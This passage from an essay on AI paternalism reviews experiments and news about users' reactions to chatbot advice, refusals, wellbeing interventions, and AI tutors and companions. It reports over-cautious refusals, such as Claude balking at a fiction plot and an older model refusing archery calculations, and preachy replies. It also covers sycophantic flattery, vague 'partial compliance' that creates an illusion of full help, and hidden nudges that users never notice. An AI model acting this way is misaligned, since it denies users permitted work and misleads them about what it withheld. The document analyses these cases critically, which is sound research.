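Polite suggestions caused the least anger and persuaded the most people. Commands were the least persuasive, although they threatened people's sense of freedom no more than verbal leakage did. Average anger was low in every group, but some people reacted as Brehm's theory predicts. One participant said the direct chatbot "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", while admitting it was right.

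Politeness also had a drawback, since many participants found the polite chatbot bland and one expected to forget what it had said. The verbal leakage chatbot held people's attention better, and some compared it to a sarcastic friend. But it made people feel guiltier than the polite one did, and one participant felt so ashamed that they would probably have skipped the meal. Cox and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the start between a blunt, coach-like style and a polite one, since people who have chosen bluntness are less likely to resent it.

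The experiment can't show how many fewer burgers people would eat after any of these replies. Participants role-played for a few minutes, followed a fixed script until the chatbot replied, and couldn't argue back. They reported what they intended to do, and one researcher sorted those intentions into categories. The comparison between styles is also flawed. Cox and colleagues told GPT-4o that the direct replies needed no reasons, while the other replies could include them, so some of the apparent advantage of politeness may come from giving reasons.

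The diet scenario also favored the chatbot, because the imagined person had already decided to eat better. Someone who likes burgers and has no plan to eat better might find even the polite version irritating.

### Unrequested help from a machine

People might mind advice less when it comes from software, because software cannot gloat, or more, because they think software should not be advising them. In the closest comparison, *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation with help from ChatGPT or a colleague. In half of the cases the worker asked for the help, and in the other half a pop-up message offered it. Harari and Amir measured how far the help made people question their own competence. This reaction is related to reactance but concerns self-image more than freedom.

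| Average threat to self-image | Colleague | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Worker asked for help | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| Help came unrequested | 2.83 | 2.70 |

People found unrequested help about equally threatening whether it came from a person or from ChatGPT. When they had asked for help, they found ChatGPT's more threatening than a person's. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague is more comfortable because colleagues expect to help each other in turn, and that this expectation does not carry over to AI.

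In a second experiment with 571 workers, the AI was an add-on to PowerPoint. The average threat was 2.47 when workers asked for help, 2.93 when the AI offered help and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when it produced a draft without asking. The last two figures do not differ significantly. This suggests that being able to decline an offer does not make it harmless, because a message like "Would you like me to proceed?" already implies that the user needs help. But an offer still leaves users in control of the presentation, and these workers were only imagining the exchange.

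Other comparisons between people and machines have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a literature review, describes an experiment in which readers found the same argument less persuasive when it was labeled as coming from an AI expert rather than a human one. Cox and colleagues cite one study in which commands about diet provoked more reactance as plain text than from a robot with humanlike gestures. In another study they cite, on saving energy and similar goals, more humanlike machines provoked more reactance.

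In the newest experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. They found the AI less annoying, rating their annoyance at 1.34 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.83 for the human adviser. But they expected to receive advice, and the AI may have annoyed them less because it agreed with them more. It affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of these differences was significant.

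How often an assistant gives advice may also matter. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions. An AI advised one group on all eight. It told the other group beforehand that it would advise only when this seemed useful, then stayed silent on two. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who considered themselves financially skilled, these final recommendations changed 53.3% of choices if the AI had been selective, compared with 38.2% if it had advised every time. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a small difference in the other direction.

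Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires confident people, who have to keep weighing it against their own judgment. Another possible explanation is that, where the selective AI stayed silent, the other AI recommended an alternative that was sometimes no better than the person's own choice, which could irritate anyone. Either way, users who think they know about food may stop paying attention to an assistant that comments on every lunch.

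Resistance can also fade. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people discussed their relationships with an AI for five days. After the first session, those whose AI used personal information about them were less inclined to take its advice than those with an ordinary version. The researchers suggest this may be reactance, since an AI that already seems to know you can feel presumptuous. Over the following days, people in every group became more willing to take the advice. But people who used the ordinary version, or one that remembered the previous day's conversation, also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. A company that measured only whether users accepted its advice would see the improvement and miss this decline.

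### Resentment and permission

Reactance matters to anyone who wants steering to work. If commands change 11% of plans and polite suggestions change 33%, a company has a reason to give up commands even if it believes it has the right to issue them. The annoyance is also a small harm to the user, which a hedonist would subtract from whatever good the advice does.

Resenting advice does not show that the advice wrongs you. A man with chest pains may be furious when an assistant tells him to call an ambulance, and the assistant may still be right to say it. In Brehm's theory, resentment depends on which freedoms people believe they have, and they can be mistaken about that. Resentment also doesn't follow Mill's distinction between harming yourself and harming others. Mill thought society had more right to interfere with conduct that affects other people, but in the experiment by Cox and colleagues,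 participants found commands about flying, water or voting less persuasive than commands about their own diet, sleep or money.

The research gives some support to Shiffrin and Quong, who argue that paternalism is wrong because of the judgment behind it. Smith and Goodnow's participants disliked unrequested help largely because of what it implied about their competence. That is evidence that people feel insulted, but whether the adviser actually insulted them depends on why the adviser spoke, which a questionnaire about the listener's feelings can't establish.

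A lack of resentment proves even less, because a user who never learns that his assistant reordered the restaurants can't resent it. A hidden nudge can therefore get the best possible score on every scale that Dillard and Shen devised. If a company trains its assistant to avoid annoying people, the assistant may learn to steer them less, to ask more politely or to steer them where they won't notice, and all three would improve its ratings. The company could tell these apart by showing a sample of users what the assistant did and asking whether they mind.

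## How users have received moralizing and wellbeing interventions

In most experiments on unrequested advice, participants only imagine the conversation. Meanwhile, companies have changed chatbots that people use every day, sometimes to protect users from themselves. The public knows about the results mainly from online complaints and the companies' own announcements.

### Updates that felt like a loss

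In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users found it colder and less flattering than its predecessor.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT. For Replika, the share of negative posts rose from 13% in the month before the update to 38% in the month after. For ChatGPT, it rose from 20% to 33%. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

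Replika's owner was responding to a regulator's worries about children, so by Gerald Dworkin's definition it was not acting paternalistically toward its adult subscribers, though some of them suffered. A company that made the lonely man's companion more distant overnight for his own good would have to weigh a similar loss against any benefit to him. De Freitas cautions that Reddit users are self-selected and probably heavier users than most, and that the study analyzed their language but did not assess their health.

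### Break reminders and rerouted conversations

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would start suggesting breaks during long sessions. Users saw a pop-up with a note that they had been chatting a while and the question "is this a good time for a break?" OpenAI also said that ChatGPT should stop answering questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and instead help people weigh the decision, which it called "guiding—not deciding".

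The pop-up is a mild intervention, since users can dismiss it with one tap. But their choice between its two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", is a poor measure of how they feel about it. Users who take the advice may just close the app, and those who find the message condescending will probably press "Keep chatting", as will those who don't mind it.

A month later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that spends longer reasoning, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reece (2025), a blogger, welcomed the plan and wished OpenAI had done it sooner. Once testing began, many users objected. On September 28, Willison (2025) quoted a statement from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledging "strong reactions".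 Turley explained that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Switching a user to another model overrides more of his choice than a pop-up does. The company replaces the model he picked with one it thinks will serve him better, and he may not find out unless he asks.

By October, OpenAI was promising to loosen its rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) quotes him as saying that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no such problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he said that new tools would let OpenAI safely relax most of the restrictions and that it would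 allow erotica for verified adults. When critics objected to the erotica, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that in a given week, about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI estimated that an updated model broke its guidelines for sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often. Clinicians who compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures for the updated model rate its replies, so they don't show whether the people who received them were better off.

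When a problem is this rare, a system that looks for it will raise many false alarms, and OpenAI says the company has to tolerate some. Suppose a system monitors a million users, of whom 1,500 are unhealthily attached to the chatbot. If it catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented), it will flag 1,200 people correctly and nearly 10,000 wrongly, so about nine in ten of the people it treats with special care won't need that care. Such a system would probably draw many complaints even if it helped the 1,200 a great deal.

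### "You're not broken"

The next complaints were about tone. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, users of GPT-5.2 Instant said on Reddit that they felt "infantilized" when it assumed they were panicking and they only wanted information. One said that telling people to calm down never works. Some users canceled their subscriptions.

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI announced a replacement model in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and conceded that the old one could seem "preachy" and "cringe", and could make unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. It said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

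To show the difference, OpenAI published both models' answers to a user who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." GPT-5.3 Instant began by saying that many people struggle with dating there, including smart and attractive ones, and that usually nothing is wrong with them. OpenAI says the new model "jumps straight into the answer" without the unhelpful opening.

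The new answer still reassures the user further down. It says that dating in the city is harder for "high-quality people", that the user might not be the problem, and that the cause is usually "not a personal failure". It also credits the user with wanting authenticity and depth. Nothing in the question supports this, though the model may have drawn on earlier chats, since it also mentions the user's upcoming move to New York. The old answer treated the user as fragile, while the new one comes close to flattery. User ratings might not reveal this problem, because people tend to like sycophantic answers.

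OpenAI's other example shows that "preachy" covers two different complaints. When a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, the old model first explained at length that it could not help anyone hit a real target. The new one asked for the bow's draw weight and the arrow's speed. The old model's caution was about weapons and was presumably meant to protect other people. Assuming that a user is panicking is closer to paternalism, because the model is then managing feelings the user may not have. A company that counts both complaints together cannot tell which kind of caution its users resent.

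### Claude's pushback

In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic says it trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more and found that this "can sometimes feel excessive to the user". It reduced the tendency in a larger model, Opus 4.5. When the models continued real conversations in which an older Claude might have been sycophantic, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. But the two models differ in other ways too, and Opus 4.5 did very well on a separate test of sycophancy in simulated conversations, so the difference probably overstates how much more sycophantic a model becomes when it is made more pleasant.

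Some users objected to the way Claude watched for signs of mental illness. During long conversations, Claude received a reminder to assess the user's ideas critically and look for symptoms. Users could read about the reminder in the model's displayed reasoning. An essay in UX Magazine called this "dehumanizing surveillance" and argued that such mechanisms should operate out of sight. Hiding the reminder would spare users the insult of reading it but also prevent them from objecting to it.

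In spring 2026, Claude kept telling people to go to sleep. Some users guessed that Anthropic had designed this for their well-being. Fortune (2026) considered that unlikely because Claude does not receive information about how much a person has used it. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behavior a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. A nurse on the night shift would have found it just as irritating whether or not anyone intended it. Companies therefore have to check for unplanned steering as well as test planned features.

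Complaints about Claude continued in July with Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), which describes a writer's attempt to plan a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after the writer explained that it was fiction, but complied without comment when the writer entered the same prompts in a new conversation. The writer later tried to provoke more pushback in about half a dozen chats and got it only once, and acknowledges that many people never encounter the problem. Such inconsistency is hard on users because it leaves them without a clear rule to plan around or dispute.

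### Different rules for teenagers and adults

OpenAI has since moved some of its most protective features into a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, launched on August 18, 2026. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that this version guides students toward solutions instead of writing their essays, and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. The student with an essay due in the morning would therefore be treated differently if she were 17.

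Some public complaints push companies to do more. Elgan complains that adults don't get the same protection as teenagers. He argues that OpenAI has shown it knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but has chosen not to do so for adults because the harms are profitable. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested the teenagers' version and called even that an unacceptable risk, Bonifacic (2026) reported in October in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

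OpenAI also describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. It says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They allow the model to be more careful in a conversation that would look harmless by itself. This could prevent some tragedies, but a user who gets an oddly wary answer may not know which earlier remark caused it.

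### Refusals that don't look like refusals

Controlled experiments can compare ways of refusing requests without relying on people who choose to complain. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States, who each judged eight replies, for 3,840 judgments in total. Participants read a neutral-sounding request and a motive to imagine having. One request was for classic jokes. The harmless motive was to collect them for a coffee-table book, and the harmful one was to rework them to offend people. Participants then rated a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance, using seven-point scales.

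| Reply | What it does | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely | Best |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information and never says that it is refusing | Best of the four kinds of refusal |
| Refusal with a reason | Declines and explains why | In between, slightly better than redirection |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers something related but safer | In between |
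| Flat refusal | Says only that it can't answer | Worst |

Zheng and colleagues report that a flat refusal lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again, compared with full compliance. Partial compliance lowered each rating by less than half as much, and it cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

The imagined motive made almost no difference to people's ratings overall, and they liked full compliance best even when that motive was bad. The best predictor of their ratings was whether the reply matched their expectations. A company might therefore annoy users less by explaining its rules beforehand, although the experiment did not test this.

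Partial compliance raises a problem of honesty. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that "appears cooperative" but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and say it creates an "illusion of compliance". A user may conclude that the chatbot has told him everything it knows, or that nobody knows more. If the man who asked for his cancer survival rates got such a reply, he might think no figures existed, whereas after a flat refusal he would at least know to look elsewhere.

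The transparency ratings are especially troubling, because people rated the vague replies as more open than a flat refusal. They had some reason to, since a flat refusal explains nothing. But this means a company cannot rely on users' impressions to judge whether its chatbot is being open.

An honest alternative to partial compliance would give the same general information and add, "I've left out the specifics." Redirection comes closest to this, and people liked it less than partial compliance. But redirection also changes the subject to something safer, so its lower rating doesn't show how much candor alone lowers ratings. Researchers could test this by showing people the same partial answer with and without that sentence. If the sentence hardly affected the ratings, companies would have no excuse for leaving it out.

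Zheng and colleagues regret that the nine language models they tested seldom used partial compliance, and that the scoring models used in training often ranked it last. Readers who put honesty first may regret this less. The results also come from single, role-played exchanges. Most of the requests risked harm to others, and users might feel differently about a vague answer meant for their own protection.

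### The moral language of refusals

Refusals can also annoy people by judging them. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analyzed how chatbots word their refusals of unsafe requests. The chatbots tended to apologize and then lecture users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

Li and colleagues found that models released by OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and only 6% cited a policy. The difference matters to users because "this would be wrong" implies that they shouldn't have asked, whereas "my guidelines don't allow this" attributes the refusal to a rule.

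Many of the requests were for help with serious crimes, where some disapproval is reasonable. Disapproval is harder to defend in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Refusals were gentlest there, yet about 40% still described what the person wanted as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that people in these conversations may already feel ashamed, and that clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude.

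Sympathetic words can also be condescending. When people asked how to hurt someone, some models told them to see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues classified this as an expression of concern, but noted that it also implies the person is ill. Users of GPT-5.2 Instant made a similar complaint about being told to breathe. Li and colleagues did not measure how anyone reacted to these refusals, so we don't know how often the wording changes what people do next.

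### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York and California have passed laws requiring some chatbots to regularly remind users that the chatbot is not human. Lawmakers hope the reminders will make users less attached to the chatbots. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion article that the reminders may not work and could do harm.

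UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* presents researchers' two main arguments. The first is that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. The second is that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder might encourage the attachment it was meant to prevent. WUWM adds that the researchers worry people may then disclose intimate things without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

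The second argument is that a reminder can harm the user. If only the chatbot makes the lonely man feel supported, a message that nobody is there may make him feel more alone. The researchers warn that, in the worst case, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

According to one argument the man would confide more, and according to the other he would feel worse, though both could be true of the same person. Neither argument shows that the reminders do more harm than good overall. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not run a trial, and they think reminders may be useful at some moments, such as during less emotional conversations. They want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

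Another reason to tell people that a chatbot is not human is that they are entitled not to be deceived. That justifies a clear statement at the start and an honest answer whenever someone asks. It is a much weaker reason to interrupt a long-time user every few hours with something he already knows. If a law requires these interruptions for the user's own good, its supporters need to show that the interruptions help him.

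### Data that would settle the matter

Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or companionship. The people who complain on Reddit are a tiny and unusual fraction of them. Users who were helped by an intervention have less reason to post. Someone who saw a break reminder at midnight and went to bed has nothing to post about, and someone who got careful answers during a crisis may not want to discuss it with strangers. Reece praised rerouting, but he was reacting to the announcement and not to being rerouted, so his praise doesn't show how the users it helped received it.

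Cancellations are better evidence that people dislike something, because the company loses money and the user loses a service. But people also cancel services that are good for them, such as gym memberships, and keep paying for ones that aren't.

OpenAI already has much of what it would need to learn more. It has estimated what share of its weekly users show signs of attachment, and says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It could show break reminders to a random half of the people who have long sessions, then compare how soon each half stops chatting. A month later, it could ask a sample of both groups how they feel about the time they spend with ChatGPT. Withholding careful answers from half of the people in acute distress would be wrong, but the company could compare two careful versions, one of which tells users about the switch and explains it.

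The company should also have clinicians read a sample of the rerouted conversations, with the users' permission, and publish how many of those users were really in distress. It could then report results separately for the people it flagged correctly and those it flagged by mistake. In the example of a million users, suppose that each of the 1,200 people flagged correctly gains 10 points of welfare and each of the 10,000 flagged wrongly loses 1. The system produces a net gain of about 2,000 points, although nearly nine in ten of the people it affects are worse off. If the gain were only 5 points per person, the system would produce a net loss of about 4,000 points, yet the volume of complaints could be the same.

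## Whether steering toward learning, friendship and health leaves users better off

A company can't tell from complaints or praise whether steering helps its users, so researchers have to measure what happens to people afterward. They have now done this in several randomized trials on learning, loneliness and mood. But most of these trials test help that people requested or a teacher arranged, while the dispute is about an assistant that promotes a good its adult user did not ask for. An AI tutor that helps a class told to use it may not help a student who only wants her essay written.

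The trials usually report effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 would move a person from the 50th percentile of a group to about the 54th.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

An assistant that writes a student's essay may leave her less able to write the next one. The clearest evidence for this worry comes from mathematics. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students practiced math with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave guidance but held back answers, or without AI. Both versions improved results during practice. On a later test without AI, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 did worse than those who had practiced without AI. The version that held back answers reduced this harm but produced no clear gain over having no AI.

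For someone who wants to learn, this counts against an assistant that hands over answers. It doesn't show that a coach is better than no help. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest in the restricted tutor once they realized it wouldn't give them the answers.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain from a tutor that mostly asks questions. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Guided Learning, a study mode in Google's Gemini, for half their math lessons, with pupils working in pairs. At the end, these classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488.

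The other classes had ordinary lessons, so the pair work and the teachers' planning may have contributed to the gain along with the AI. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments, data collection ended on December 10, 2025, five days after the last lessons. The result therefore doesn't show how much the pupils retained.

Pupils who were already good at math gained the most. If Google's estimated pattern is a straight line, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who started equally far below gained about 0.06. Arneson defends paternalism partly because it helps people who choose badly. A company can't assume that steering will mainly benefit the people who most need it, although being weak at math is not the same as choosing badly.

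University instructors may know better than a software company what help students need. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools on 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and math classes, whose instructors had designed the tools. Instructors know their students and have an accepted role in teaching them. A company that makes a general assistant lacks both advantages, so it cannot assume that its own steering would work as well or be as welcome.

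### Help that learners do not seek

When pupils can choose whether to ask an AI tutor for help, many rarely do. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. They randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy, an online practice program, and its AI tutor Khanmigo during daily remedial math sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other research would predict from the same practice without the AI.

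Pupils could open Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, with one click, and 96% of those whose messages the researchers could examine tried it. But the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Chalkbeat that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students. According to LA School Report, students using another AI tutoring program averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

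In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. This suggests a limit to what defaults can do, though it was not a randomized test. A pupil has to use the tutor to learn from it, whereas a burger customer who does nothing still gets the meal the assistant preselected.

A tutor can also help before a pupil asks. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 pupils in the same school district, using a math program called NUMI. Half of the pupils saw a worked solution when they made a mistake. For the other half, an AI tutor led them through the problem step by step after a first mistake, whether or not they had asked for help. The program also required half of the pupils, chosen at random, to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

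Among pupils who had to meet this requirement, the AI tutor made the next answer after a mistake 8.5 percentage points more likely to be correct. It also added almost three minutes to the time pupils needed to get back to a correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of the pupils with the AI tutor correctly answered a question like those in the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.065). Still, this is the closest any of these trials comes to testing unrequested help with learning, and the result is mildly encouraging.

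The requirement itself was less successful. Among pupils without the AI, it raised the share who got three answers in a row right by 28.7 percentage points but did not improve their scores a week later. A company that forced users to practice and judged the results by how many finished would conclude that the policy was a large success, even if nobody had learned more.

Pupils in a supervised class also can't easily leave. An adult who faces three extra minutes of questions after every mistake can close the window, and the assistant can't teach people who leave out of annoyance.

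### Companion chatbots and human company

The lonely man's chatbot could try to be a better friend to him or help him meet other people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the first approach. They altered a language model's internal calculations to make five versions, from one that joked, expressed emotion and took a personal interest in the user to one that was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

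The warmer, relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with the colder ones. The estimated effect on social health, a measure combining loneliness and social ties, was 0.04 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.02 to 0.10. But people who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They also rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

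About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will develop this pattern for every 23 who use a warmer version instead of a colder one. This finding weakens the case for an AI companion that behaves like a friend, but it doesn't show that steering people toward human friends would help them. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, so a benefit or harm to people who see few others may not show up in the averages.

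In another experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also had more in-person contact. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. About 8% of the two-week group mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot.

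The longer break had no measurable effect on people's emotional state or broader well-being. The effect on loneliness was about a third of the smallest effect the researchers designed the study to detect, so the experiment should be repeated before a company relies on it. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%).

Everyone in the experiment had agreed to stop for $40 a week, so their experience is weak evidence of how a man would fare if his chatbot cut him off without asking. Zhao and colleagues don't recommend giving up AI. They want assistants that actively support contact between people, but neither their experiment nor Kirk's tested one. It is therefore unclear whether a remark about the choir would get the man out of the house or whether he would carry on talking to the chatbot.

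Surveys can't fill this gap. If people who use AI companions are lonelier than others, the companions may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may be more likely to use them.

### Advice about health and personal problems

*Tailored to you* reports that Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people who had 20-minute conversations with an AI reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Anderson and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that users readily take such advice but their well-being does not improve.

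A company therefore can't use the number of people who follow its assistant's suggestions to show that the assistant does them good. The result also may not carry over to steering, because advice in a conversation about someone's own problem is closer to requested help than a remark about fries is. People don't accept everything an AI tells them, either. *Tailored to you* describes another experiment in which they seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

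A program designed to improve mental health had slightly better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) compared people who used it over a semester with a control group. Loneliness fell in both groups, but more among users. Users also became slightly calmer, with a standardized effect of 0.04, but no more energetic. A combined score for positive feelings did not change measurably in either group.

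People who join a mental health trial have some idea of what the program is for. The result is therefore better evidence for the opt-in coach that Anderson and colleagues propose than for an assistant that brings up a user's health unprompted.

These findings about mood are little help with the burger order, because smaller meals could lower the customer's blood pressure without changing how he feels. A trial of steering people's diets therefore needs physical measurements.

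### Measures that a defender of deference could accept

In every trial, researchers have to count some outcome as good. Someone who thinks an assistant should defer to its user would accept some of these outcomes more readily than others.

| Measure | Who used it | Could a defender of deference accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Math scores | Google, Oreopoulos and Low, Oreopoulos and colleagues | Yes, for learners who want to get better at math |
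| Loneliness | Kirk and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Mostly, because people report a lack that they feel themselves |
| Contact in person | Zhao and colleagues | Only for people who want more of it |
| Sadness when a chat ends | Kirk and colleagues | Not by itself, since people also miss things that are good for them |
| Following the AI's advice | Luettgau and colleagues | No, because it measures the AI's influence and not the user's benefit |
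| Sense of competence and autonomy | Zhao and colleagues | Yes |

The difference between loneliness and contact matters most for people like the contented hermit, who may see nobody for a month and report no loneliness. A company that judged its chatbot by how many people its users met would count him as a failure, while one that measured loneliness would have no reason to push him to meet people. An objective-list theorist who thinks friendship is good for the hermit anyway would find the loneliness measure too narrow.

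In the follow-up survey by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported more competence and more autonomy than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations each. If this holds up, an assistant that does whatever people ask may leave them feeling less in charge of their own lives, which is a problem for defenders of deference. But these people had chosen to abstain, and most of them managed it. Keeping a difficult promise could make anyone feel more capable, and people might feel less capable if a company imposed the same two weeks on them.

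### A trial that could decide the question

A trial of unrequested steering would need adults who already use an assistant and have not asked it to improve their lives. They would agree to take part knowing that the assistant's behavior might change, but not how. This partial consent is a compromise, because under Gerald Dworkin's definition, steering that people had fully agreed to would not be paternalistic. Before the trial, participants would write down what they wanted from the coming year, and the researchers would keep these answers from the assistant.

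The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four versions:

1. The assistant does what the user asks and answers questions honestly.
2. It also makes one offer where relevant, such as help with a thesis or the time of a choir rehearsal, and drops the subject if the user declines.
3. It repeats the offer in later conversations and gives reasons.
4. It adds friction, for example by asking for a rough paragraph before it writes an essay, or by pausing a late chat for ten minutes.

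After six months, participants would write something without AI, have their blood pressure taken, and report how lonely they felt and how often they saw other people. They would also reread what they had written at the start and judge how much progress they had made. Everyone would then go back to the first version, and the researchers would repeat the measurements six months later to see which effects lasted. They would need to record the use of other chatbots throughout, since friction achieves little if people use another chatbot for their essays.

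Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 1,570 people in each. Many more would have to start, since only 981 of 2,539 recruits finished the month-long trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). At that rate, a trial with four groups would need about 16,000 recruits, whom a large AI company could find far more easily than a university. The researchers would also have to follow up with people who quit, because the people most annoyed by the friction would probably leave first, and omitting them would make the friction look better than it was.

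At the end, the researchers would tell participants what the assistant had been doing and let them choose which version to keep. If a single offer worked as well as repeated offers or friction, a company would have no reason to go further. If friction improved people's writing and blood pressure and most of them chose to keep it, defenders of deference could no longer argue that these users had known best, though they could still say that the choice belonged to the users. The results would be hardest to interpret if friction improved both but most people rejected it once they knew about it. Many objective-list theorists would say that it had left these people better off in those respects, while someone who accepts the endorsement constraint would want to know whether they at least valued the improvements.
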